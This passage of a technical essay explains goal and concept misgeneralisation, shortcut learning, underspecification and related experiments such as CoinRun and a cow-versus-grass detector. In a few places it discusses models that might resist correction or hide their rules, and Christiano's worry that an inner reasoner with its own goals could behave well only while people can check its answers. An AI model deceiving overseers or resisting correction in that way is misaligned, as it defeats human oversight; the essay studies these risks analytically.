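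A reader of the essay replied that such toy cases are possible, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimisation. The essay anticipates this by imagining a larger agent with the same structure, whose rules call on powerful subroutines to do things like prove theorems or plan routes. These subroutines may search, but the fault is in the rules that choose between them. The disagreement matters for inspecting models, because a tool that looked for an explicitly represented objective would find none in the lander. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* tentatively thinks that the most worrying models do search internally. If so, that could help researchers divide them into parts and inspect each one.

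*Outer vs inner misalignment* accepts both a behavioural and a cognitive sense of "misaligned". In the behavioural sense, a model is misaligned if it acts competently but undesirably, as the grass detector does. In the cognitive sense, a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how good the model estimates those outcomes to be. A model with no such representation is "neither aligned nor misaligned". Testing the detector on more photographs can't settle which sense to use, because both sides already agree about what it does.

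The behavioural sense of misalignment is enough to find and repair the detector's rule, but it doesn't imply everything that people associate with the word. An agent with a goal might resist correction because correction would interfere with the goal. Nothing about the grass detector suggests that it would resist retraining or hide its rule from its makers.

### Whether there is one correct generalisation

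Another objection is that the word "misgeneralisation" seems to imply that the training data could be generalised in only one natural way, which the model failed to learn. The cow photographs could be generalised in at least two natural ways. A detector that applies the grass rule to beaches makes no error of inference, because that rule fit all of its training data.

A programmer whose software does something she didn't plan will say that it did the wrong thing, even though the computer followed every instruction, because she is judging the software against her plan. "Misgeneralisation" can likewise mean a departure from what the model's designers wanted, without implying that a cleverer learner would have inferred their wishes from the same training photographs.

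A more serious problem is that "misaligned" covers two different faults. One cow detector might have a single concept that nearly matches "cow", such as a large animal with a patchy coat. It would miss a plain black cow and accept a spotted horse, whatever the background. Another might have no such concept and instead add up weak evidence from grass, fences, brown patches and open sky. The total is high enough on farms, but on a beach most of the usual evidence is missing, so the detector misses even a cow in plain view.

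Calling the second fault misgeneralisation is odd, because the model had no concept of a cow to extend wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues' comparison with evolution raises the same difficulty. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but people generally don't value the frequency of their genes. Langosco and colleagues mention that people want things like food and love instead. These wants served reproduction fairly well in the past, but they could stop doing so without anyone misunderstanding reproduction.

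Correcting the first detector requires examples of borderline animals, such as black cows and spotted horses, whereas correcting the second requires photographs that separate the cues, such as those showing only a cow or only a fence. Better understanding may not help the second detector at all if its final answer still depends on the old mixture of cues, as it may have in some of the pictures Bersch and colleagues examined.

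The boundary between learning one wrong concept and learning a mixture of cues isn't sharp. One can describe any weighted mixture as a single strange concept, just as Shah and colleagues describe the flight-booking assistant's weights on cost, stops and night flights as one goal. The steady decline that Bersch and colleagues measured as backgrounds became less suitable looks more like a mixture of cues than one wrong concept. For classifiers, "concept misgeneralisation" is a more modest name than goal misgeneralisation, because it describes the error by the concept the answers track, without assuming that the model has a goal. It fits the wolf and husky classifier well.

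### Inputs with no intended answer

We can judge a model by its designers' intentions only on inputs for which they intended some output. Unlike the cow on the beach, which still had a correct label, a photograph of an aeroplane has no right answer for a classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog", and neither label is closer to what anyone wanted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

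One reply is that the designers did want the system to report that the picture is neither a cat nor a dog, but gave it no output for this, so the failure is a misspecification. Many engineers try to recover this third answer from the classifier's confidence or internal features. Li and colleagues argue that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns the features that separate its classes from each other, and nothing in its training requires it to learn those that separate them from everything else. An aeroplane may have a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, and the classifier will then confidently label it a dog.

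In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They tried to detect the dogs with a standard method that measures how far a picture's features lie from those seen in training. The method had a 53.7% chance of rating a random dog picture as stranger than a random picture from the familiar classes, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested confidence-based methods on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these methods accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

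Increasing scale improved detection only slowly. On a difficult test, no detection method using the features of even the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, could reduce error to 5%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

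Faulty tests can exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the score from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper distinguishes this flaw from the limitation Li and colleagues describe, which better benchmarks would not remove.

A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't give the right answer for an aeroplane, so "misaligned" describes its error poorly, even if it calls every aeroplane a dog. The word fits better when the model could have given the wanted answer. For example, a language model that invents an answer could have said that it didn't know.

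### Skill and aim in a single mapping

Even where a right answer exists, it is hard to tell whether a classifier's error reflects a lack of skill or a different aim. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with adversarial examples. Suppose a change too small for people to notice turns a classifier's answer from "cow" to "no cow". The same wrong answer could have either of two explanations. The network may have malfunctioned and failed to detect the cow. Or the change may have altered a faint pattern that really did predict the label in training, in which case the network detected the pattern correctly, but people didn't want it to use that pattern.

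Reinforcement learning makes it easier to separate capabilities from goals because it defines a problem by its dynamics and its reward. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) gives the value of that step. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and goals to the reward. In a game where the agent is meant to collect a coin, an experimenter can move the coin without changing how running and jumping work. An agent that then dies or gets stuck lacks capability, while one that clears every obstacle but misses the coin and reaches the end of the level has the capability but not the intended goal.

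An image classifier's task has no such division, since training supplies only pairs of pictures and labels. The tuning test described earlier is a partial substitute, because it can show whether a detector already has features useful for finding cows. The separation is easier when a supervised model produces a sequence of actions. A model that has learned to drive from recordings might stay in its lane and avoid other cars but take the wrong exit. An observer could then score its driving and its choice of route separately. The objection is therefore more serious for a cow detector than for a language model that carries out long tasks.

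### Whether a model can be too far from its data to be dangerous

An argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests a limit on how bad these failures can be. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a system doesn't know how to handle a new situation and performs poorly, from malign ones, in which it competently serves an unintended goal. He argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes a model intelligent only by improving its results on the training data, so a part of the model that never does anything on those data can't be intelligent. Since a malign failure requires intelligence, it must come from parts that were already active during training and behave badly under new conditions. Christiano concludes that people could look for these parts by examining the model on its training data, before anything has gone wrong.

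The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* builds on this with a stronger claim, the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". It assumes that the loss function itself is aligned, and proposes that a model too far from its training data to be aligned won't act intelligently either. One reply began "I definitely don't believe this!" It agreed that the same machinery operates during and after training, but pointed out that this doesn't mean the machinery is still directed at the same goal. Another reply argued that a model relies on abstractions, and that the ones its alignment depends on may fail before the ones its capabilities depend on.

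Shortcuts support Christiano's argument and contradict the conjecture. The grass detector's method of finding grass ran on every training photograph and still works on a beach, where it correctly finds no grass. The model is therefore skilled even though its answer is wrong. Someone examining the model on the original farm photographs could in principle have discovered that its answer depended on the grass.

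The conjecture does better further from the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input at all:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

If half the training photographs show cows, this answer is a 50% probability of "cow". Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the output depends more on terms that are the same for every input. A model in this state has lost its skill as well as its alignment, as the conjecture predicts. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

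So a shortcut is probably riskiest on inputs moderately far from the training data, where its feature is still easy to recognise but no longer goes with the right answer. An input's overall unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to this risk, because a photograph could be strange in almost every way and still contain a clear patch of grass.

The constant answer isn't necessarily safe either. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model could name one of ten classes or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. A model trained to predict the points for each choice therefore tended to fall back on abstaining as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained. The designers'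 choice of loss function affects what a model does even when it fails.

A commenter on *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* suggested the more direct safeguard of shutting a system down whenever its inputs don't fit a compressed model of the training data. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit would then shut down when it detected daylight. Another commenter replied that a new machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass this check and still lead the robot to misbehave. The check could also miss an empty meadow shown to the grass detector, because the meadow looks much like the detector's training photographs.

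### What more capability and better data would change

The distinction between breakdown and competent error matters most when people decide whether to make a model more capable. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent poses only the risk of accidents. An accident can still be very serious if the system controls something important. The argument applies only weakly to the cow detector, which could output only "cow" or "no cow" however skilled it became. The danger grows when a model can choose among many actions, or when other systems act on its outputs without checking them.

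The distinction also affects what to change in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many different levels, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent learned to handle obstacles and not to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved its pursuit of the coin. More levels of the original kind would have given the agent more practice but would not have trained it to favour the coin over the end of the level. A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze experiment, the same researchers placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

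A larger model trained on the original farm photographs could still identify cows by the grass around them. It might rely on the animal instead, but the photographs alone don't favor that, and Chen and colleagues found that larger Codex models were more affected by buggy examples. If a detector can't distinguish the animal, however, a larger model or more pictures of cows may be the right remedy. Real classifiers probably need both kinds of repair.

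## What learning theory says about which rule is learned

The cow rule and the grass rule give the same answer to every farm photograph, so their losses are equal on any number of such photographs, whatever the loss function. Which rule a model learns therefore depends partly on chance and partly on a bias that all training runs share.

### How much depends on the random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar expected loss on the training distribution. This is stricter than requiring the models to fit the same examples, because they must also do similarly well on held-out data from that distribution.

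D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic forecast. The model's two parameters are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the counts. At the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. In the simulations, the starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

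They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with more pre-training, from a single pre-trained version. They ran all the copies on stress tests, which are designed to reveal behaviour that ordinary held-back data do not. Some of these tests used artificially degraded ImageNet pictures, and another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

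| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on degraded ones. The copies also had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but often disagreed about individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes.

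A test of language models came closer to showing which rule each model had learned. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to score how similar two sentences are, using a different random seed each time. All hundred models did about equally well on the standard test. They then measured whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so the seed affected how strongly a model relied on a gender shortcut.

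Choosing the best seed after training is not a reliable fix. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks for which a program can prove that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but the correlation was as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost dataset. Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether one model design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence is needed to claim that one is better.

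But the seed explains only a small part of the failure in the table. Pixelation cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between the fifty copies was 2.4. Some of the shared decline may reflect the detail that pixelation destroys. The rest could come from a rule that all the copies learned, either because it worked on the training data or because the training procedure was biased toward it.

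### When the data reward the shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the first of these cases formally. They split an input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and compare the training distribution with the distribution in use:

- in training, not (z_spurious ⊥ y | z_core);
- in use, z_spurious ⊥ y | z_core.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So in training, the spurious feature helps predict the label y even when the core feature is already known, but when the model is in use, it adds no information beyond the core feature. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious feature.

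Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of several search programs will do best at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. Some of these programs only compare values to see which is lower. Stretching the scale of values unevenly, without changing their order, does not affect how such a program searches, but it did affect the predictions of a model that used every available feature. That model explained 85% of the variation in performance on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged explained 45% on both. The gap between 85% and 45% on the original problems shows that the other features carried extra information there, as the definition requires.

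When a shortcut meets this definition, a model that uses it has a lower expected loss on the training distribution, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen the case for using it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. If half the farm photographs were too blurred to show the animal clearly, grass would be a useful extra clue, and the detector's reliance on it would be structural. If every cow is in plain view, grass adds no useful information, but a model may still rely on it because of underspecification.

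### A worked example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every training input have two features, a core feature equal to y and a shortcut equal to 3y. A linear rule computes the weighted sum w₁ × core + w₂ × shortcut and answers with its sign. The three rules below all give a sum of exactly y on every training example, so they have the same training loss under any loss function.

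| Weights (core, shortcut) | Total in training | Shortcut removed (set to 0) | Shortcut reversed (−3y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | y | y | y |
| (0, 1/3) | y | 0, no answer | −y |
| (0.1, 0.3) | y | 0.1y | −0.8y |

The last of these is the maximum-margin rule. An example's margin is its label times the total, so a large margin means a correct answer with room to spare. The maximum-margin rule has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

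minimise w₁² + w₂² subject to w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest vector that meets this condition is (0.1, 0.3), which points in the direction (1, 3). In training, the core feature contributes 0.1 to the margin and the shortcut contributes 0.9. If the shortcut is removed, the rule is still right every time because the core feature is enough. If the shortcut is reversed, the total is 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, so the rule is wrong every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

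An engineer who tested this rule only by removing the shortcut would find nothing wrong with it. The rule also falls outside Tanaka and colleagues' definition of shortcut learning, because the core feature already determines the label and the shortcut, 3y, adds no information. The maximum-margin rule uses the shortcut only because it is larger, so a smaller weight on it produces the same change in the total. If the shortcut were c·y, the weights would be (1, c)/(1 + c²), and reversing the shortcut would make the rule fail whenever c is greater than 1. With c = 0.5, the weights are (0.8, 0.4) and the rule still classifies correctly after the reversal. Recording the shortcut in different units could therefore change how the rule generalises.

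### Why gradient descent finds this rule

Nothing in an ordinary loss function mentions margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless moves towards the maximum-margin rule. Their theorem applies to linear models when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, the steps are small enough, and the loss falls off exponentially for large margins, as the common logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) does. The weights after t steps are then

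w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that its effect on the direction fades.

With such a loss, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so the weights never stop growing. As they grow, each example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially with its margin. Soon nearly all the influence comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the weights turn in the direction that increases those margins.

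The weights can turn toward the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction has typically shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t. In the two-feature example, every training example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 3), so a model that starts from zero weights has the maximum-margin direction from the first step. But suppose it starts from (3, −1). After training has added s·(1, 3) to the weights, the training margin is 10s and the margin on reversed inputs is 6 − 8s. The model classifies reversed inputs correctly until s reaches 0.75, when its training loss is about 0.0006. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes roughly 1,800 steps. Training accuracy is perfect from the first step, so it can't be used to detect the change.

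Other loss functions don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) points out that networks also learn shortcuts when trained with squared error, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. It concludes that the preference for large margins is not the only cause. In the two-feature example, squared error also leads to the shortcut when the weights start at zero, where they reach exactly (0.1, 0.3) and stop. Starting from (3, −1), they stop at (3.1, −0.7), which handles reversed inputs correctly. The starting weights therefore permanently determine which rule is learned under squared error, whereas their effect eventually fades under logistic loss.

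It is less certain how far this applies to deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine learning research, later work extended the theorem to a class of deep networks and found that margins kept growing on two small image datasets after the networks had fitted all their training examples. However, real training usually stops long before any limit. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) trained image classifiers to at least 99% training accuracy, using different values of a constant that multiplies the network's output. For one network, lowering this constant from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%. The test images came from the training distribution, so the result isn't directly about shortcuts, but it shows that a setting engineers rarely tune can affect what a network learns from data it already fits.

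### Why a few counterexamples may not help

In the two-feature example, a single counterexample with features (y, −3y) would solve the problem. The weights would have to satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest that do are (1, 0). Real inputs have many other features, though, which a model can use to memorise the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input had a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 noise features. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, including the roughly 100 where the shortcut didn't match the label, but it scored below 40% on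 the test data. It got about 90% of test examples right when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

The model handled the exceptions in training by giving small weights to the noise features. If these weights are the sum of the exceptions' noise values, each multiplied by its example's label, the margin of every exception rises in proportion to the number of noise features. The other examples' margins shift randomly, by an amount that grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise features, the model can therefore correct its exceptions with comparatively little effect on the other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that, when the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions are few enough, the maximum-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples,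 so the explanation does not require an oversized model.

They propose loss functions that push all margins towards the same value. In their setting, with fewer features than examples, a rule can give every example the same margin only if it uses the core feature alone. Their losses reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks. However, the remedy requires training data with some exceptions to the shortcut. In the two-feature example without a counterexample, all three rules in the table already give every example a margin of 1, so preferring equal margins doesn't favor any of them.

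### Simple rules are learned first

A model may learn a shortcut instead of the core feature because the shortcut is larger or because it is simpler. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

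They proved that the network learns the shortcut first. Its weight on the third number grows exponentially early in training. The network then classifies most examples with large margins, so they have little further influence on the weights, and learning of the two-number rule stalls. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on those where it disagrees. This happens after about as much training data as the network would need to learn the two-number rule if there were no shortcut. An accuracy of 0% on a two-way choice means the network is making a systematic error by following the shortcut even where it is wrong.

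The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so it covers only very strong shortcuts. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the two-number rule, but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a more general account of when a learner should move from a simple rule to a complex one in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression, so the best rule is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to record the labels it fails to predict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and the cow rule 10,000, and that the grass rule is wrong on 1% of photographs while the cow rule is never wrong. Recording the grass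 rule's exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per photograph, so the cow rule needs fewer bits in total only after about 120,000 photographs. If the grass rule has no exceptions, the cow rule always needs more bits.

On this account, more data helps when it rules out a simple shortcut. It can also do harm, because a larger dataset may justify learning a complicated but unreliable cue about the surroundings when a smaller one would not.

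The feature a network uses depends on more than simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In their synthetic tasks, linear models had little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced such a bias. The two-feature example shows that a linear model can also be biased if the features differ enough in size.

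Researchers also disagree about where the preference for simplicity comes from. Some attribute it to gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found it in untrained networks with random weights and attributed it to the function that each neuron applies to its input. The paper also covers experiments in which deeper networks were more prone to shortcuts. If the preference is built into the architecture, a different training method may not remove it, but the method still affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. When a planted shortcut was faint, gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the digit in the picture. When the shortcut was strong, Muon did better because it learned both the digit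 and the shortcut. Neither method is safer in general, since neither is given any information about which feature the designers meant.

### A network's prior and ours

Another way to describe all these preferences is as a prior, which is how plausible each rule is before any data arrive. For an ideal Bayesian learner, two rules that predict the training labels equally well keep their original odds:

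P(cow rule | data) / P(grass rule | data) = P(cow rule) / P(grass rule).

Adding a million correctly labelled farm photographs wouldn't change this ratio. People favour the cow rule because they already know that a cow on a beach is still a cow. A network lacks this information unless its earlier training supplied it.

Christiano argues that this is a safety problem as well as a practical nuisance. Fitting a neural network implicitly uses a prior that differs from ours, so the network needs more data than a person would and may extrapolate in ways we wouldn't endorse, even from perfect labels. One reassurance is that any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions given enough data. A prior is universal if, for each computable alternative, it gives every outcome at least some fixed fraction of the probability the alternative gives it. But that fraction can be tiny, so a real, finite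 dataset may not be enough.

A few relevant counterexamples would correct an ideal learner. Suppose its prior favours the grass rule by a million to one, and it then sees correctly labelled photographs of cows on sand. If the cow rule gives each label a probability of 99% and the grass rule gives it 1%, each photograph shifts the odds by a factor of 99. Three photographs almost cancel the prior, and a fourth reverses it. A real network can instead learn a rule such as "grass, except in these four pictures", and Puli and colleagues' model learned a rule of this kind.

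Christiano's larger worry is that a learner with a poor prior might best explain its data indirectly, by producing a reasoner that has a better prior and letting it make the predictions. If the reasoner has its own goals, it might predict well only while people can check its answers. Such a reasoner would be a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is in practice. The simpler point about extrapolation doesn't depend on this scenario, and the theorems on shortcuts support that point directly.

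The remedy Christiano favours is to give the network a better prior. People would judge the plausibility of a written body of background knowledge, Z, and how well Z predicts each training label. A search would then look for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

For the cow detector, Z might include the statement that animals keep their shape when the ground beneath them changes. People would use the best Z to label some of the new inputs, and engineers would train a network on those labels. The network would then work only on the kind of input it had trained on, and people would do the extrapolation using knowledge they can read. This would take far more work than ordinary training. It should make the network more likely to generalise as people do, but it doesn't guarantee that.

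### Testing against requirements the model has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's approach works without knowledge of the network's prior. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Under an ordinary PAC guarantee, a model that does well on a sample will probably do about as well on new examples from the same distribution. The guarantee applies equally to the grass detector, which does very well on new photographs of farms.

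Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Aligned-PAC framework replaces the single loss and distribution with a large family of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ): a loss function, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. For a cow detector, one requirement might be an error rate of at most 5% on photographs taken on beaches, and another might set the same limit for photographs taken in snow. A self-driving system could have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in rare emergencies. Because each requirement has its own threshold, better imitation can't make up for too many collisions.

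The framework assumes a probability distribution T over all the requirements that matter. Let r_t(h) be the average loss of model h on requirement t. The model's risk is its average squared violation,

R(h; T) = E[max(r_t(h) − τ_t, 0)²],

and the misalignment gap compares this with the risk on the requirements used in training:

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr).

Suppose the training requirements contain only farms, while half of T consists of cows on sand or snow, each with a threshold of 5%. The grass detector has no violations on farms, and for simplicity suppose it has none in the rest of T. It gets every cow on sand or snow wrong, so each has a squared violation of 0.95², or about 0.90, and the detector's gap is about 0.45. A model that guessed on those photographs would have a gap of about 0.10. The measure therefore gives consistent errors more weight than guessing, but only because a consistently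 wrong model makes more errors, and the gap doesn't show which rule produced them.

Theorem 1 gives the amount of testing that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more. The tester draws N fresh requirements from T and k examples for each, where

N = ⌈8 log(4/δ)/ε²⌉ and k = ⌈1/ε⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. The tester also draws N times from the training requirements, again with k new examples each time, so the total is 2Nk examples. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, and 70,120 examples in all. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the total to 560,920. A more elaborate estimator needs a number of examples that grows only with 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

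An error of 0.1 is also less strict than it sounds, because the violations are squared. A model that exceeded every threshold in T by 0.3 would have a risk of only 0.09.

A narrower test needs fewer examples. It accepts a model only if the model passes every requirement in a randomly drawn set. With 60 requirements and 35 examples for each, or 2,100 examples in all, a model that misses more than 10% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. If a fifth of T consisted of cows on sand, the chance of drawing none of them in 60 tries would be less than two in a million. However, a good model can fail by chance, particularly if its true loss is close to a threshold.

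These guarantees hold for any model, however it was trained and whatever rule it learned. They require that the model is fixed before testing, that every loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the tester draws the requirements and examples independently. If engineers change the model in response to the results, they need fresh requirements to test it again.

The most demanding assumption is that the requirements come from a family that represents what people want. If nobody thought of beaches, T would contain none, and the grass detector could pass any number of tests. Thousands of nearly identical requirements about farms would satisfy the formula without adding much information. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent write the requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

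The theorems on testing also don't explain how to train a model that would pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier ones violated, and then picks one of them at random for each use. Its guarantee covers only the training requirements and assumes that each training run succeeds by some margin. With 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound requires 24,355 models, though fewer may be enough in practice. The main question they leave open is when success on the training requirements carries over to unseen ones. This is the original problem with requirements in place of photographs, since many models can satisfy all the training requirements and still differ on the next one.

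## Controlled experiments that make two rules compete

It is hard to predict which rule a real network will learn, but an experiment can show which one it has learned. The experimenter chooses an intended rule and an unintended one, and builds training data on which the two always or nearly always give the same answer. After training, the experimenter tests the model on inputs where the rules give different answers and counts how many of the model's answers match each rule.

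When a task has only two possible answers, accuracy far below chance is a sign that the model has learned the wrong rule well, as the grass detector had. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of this when there are many possible answers, so it is more useful to measure how often the model gives the answer that the unintended rule predicts. Both measurements need a baseline, because a model can match a rule by accident.

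### Running past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the rules "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every level.

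The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on these levels kept running to the end after the coin had moved. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still run into it sometimes, so the researchers also worked out how often that would happen. Their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin still had some influence on them.

*CoinRun* (2023) found even less influence. Its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Without this baseline, the agent would seem to have partly learned to look for coins.

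Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, which greatly reduced how often their agents missed it. Doing so in a larger share of levels reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but scattered the coins only over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Each agent has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which closely resembles a supervised model because it learns to predict how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's predictions for 950 images from the game. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions touching the end wall, while the actor, as described earlier, ran straight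 on through the wall when it could. So two parts of one agent, trained together on the same reward, learned different unintended targets.

### Colour against shape in a maze

The unintended target in CoinRun is a direction, but Langosco and colleagues also tested a conflict between two visual features. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, this was goal misgeneralisation, because it could still find its way through the maze but went to the wrong object.

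In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test the obvious explanation that the agent had learned to "go to yellow things". They noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

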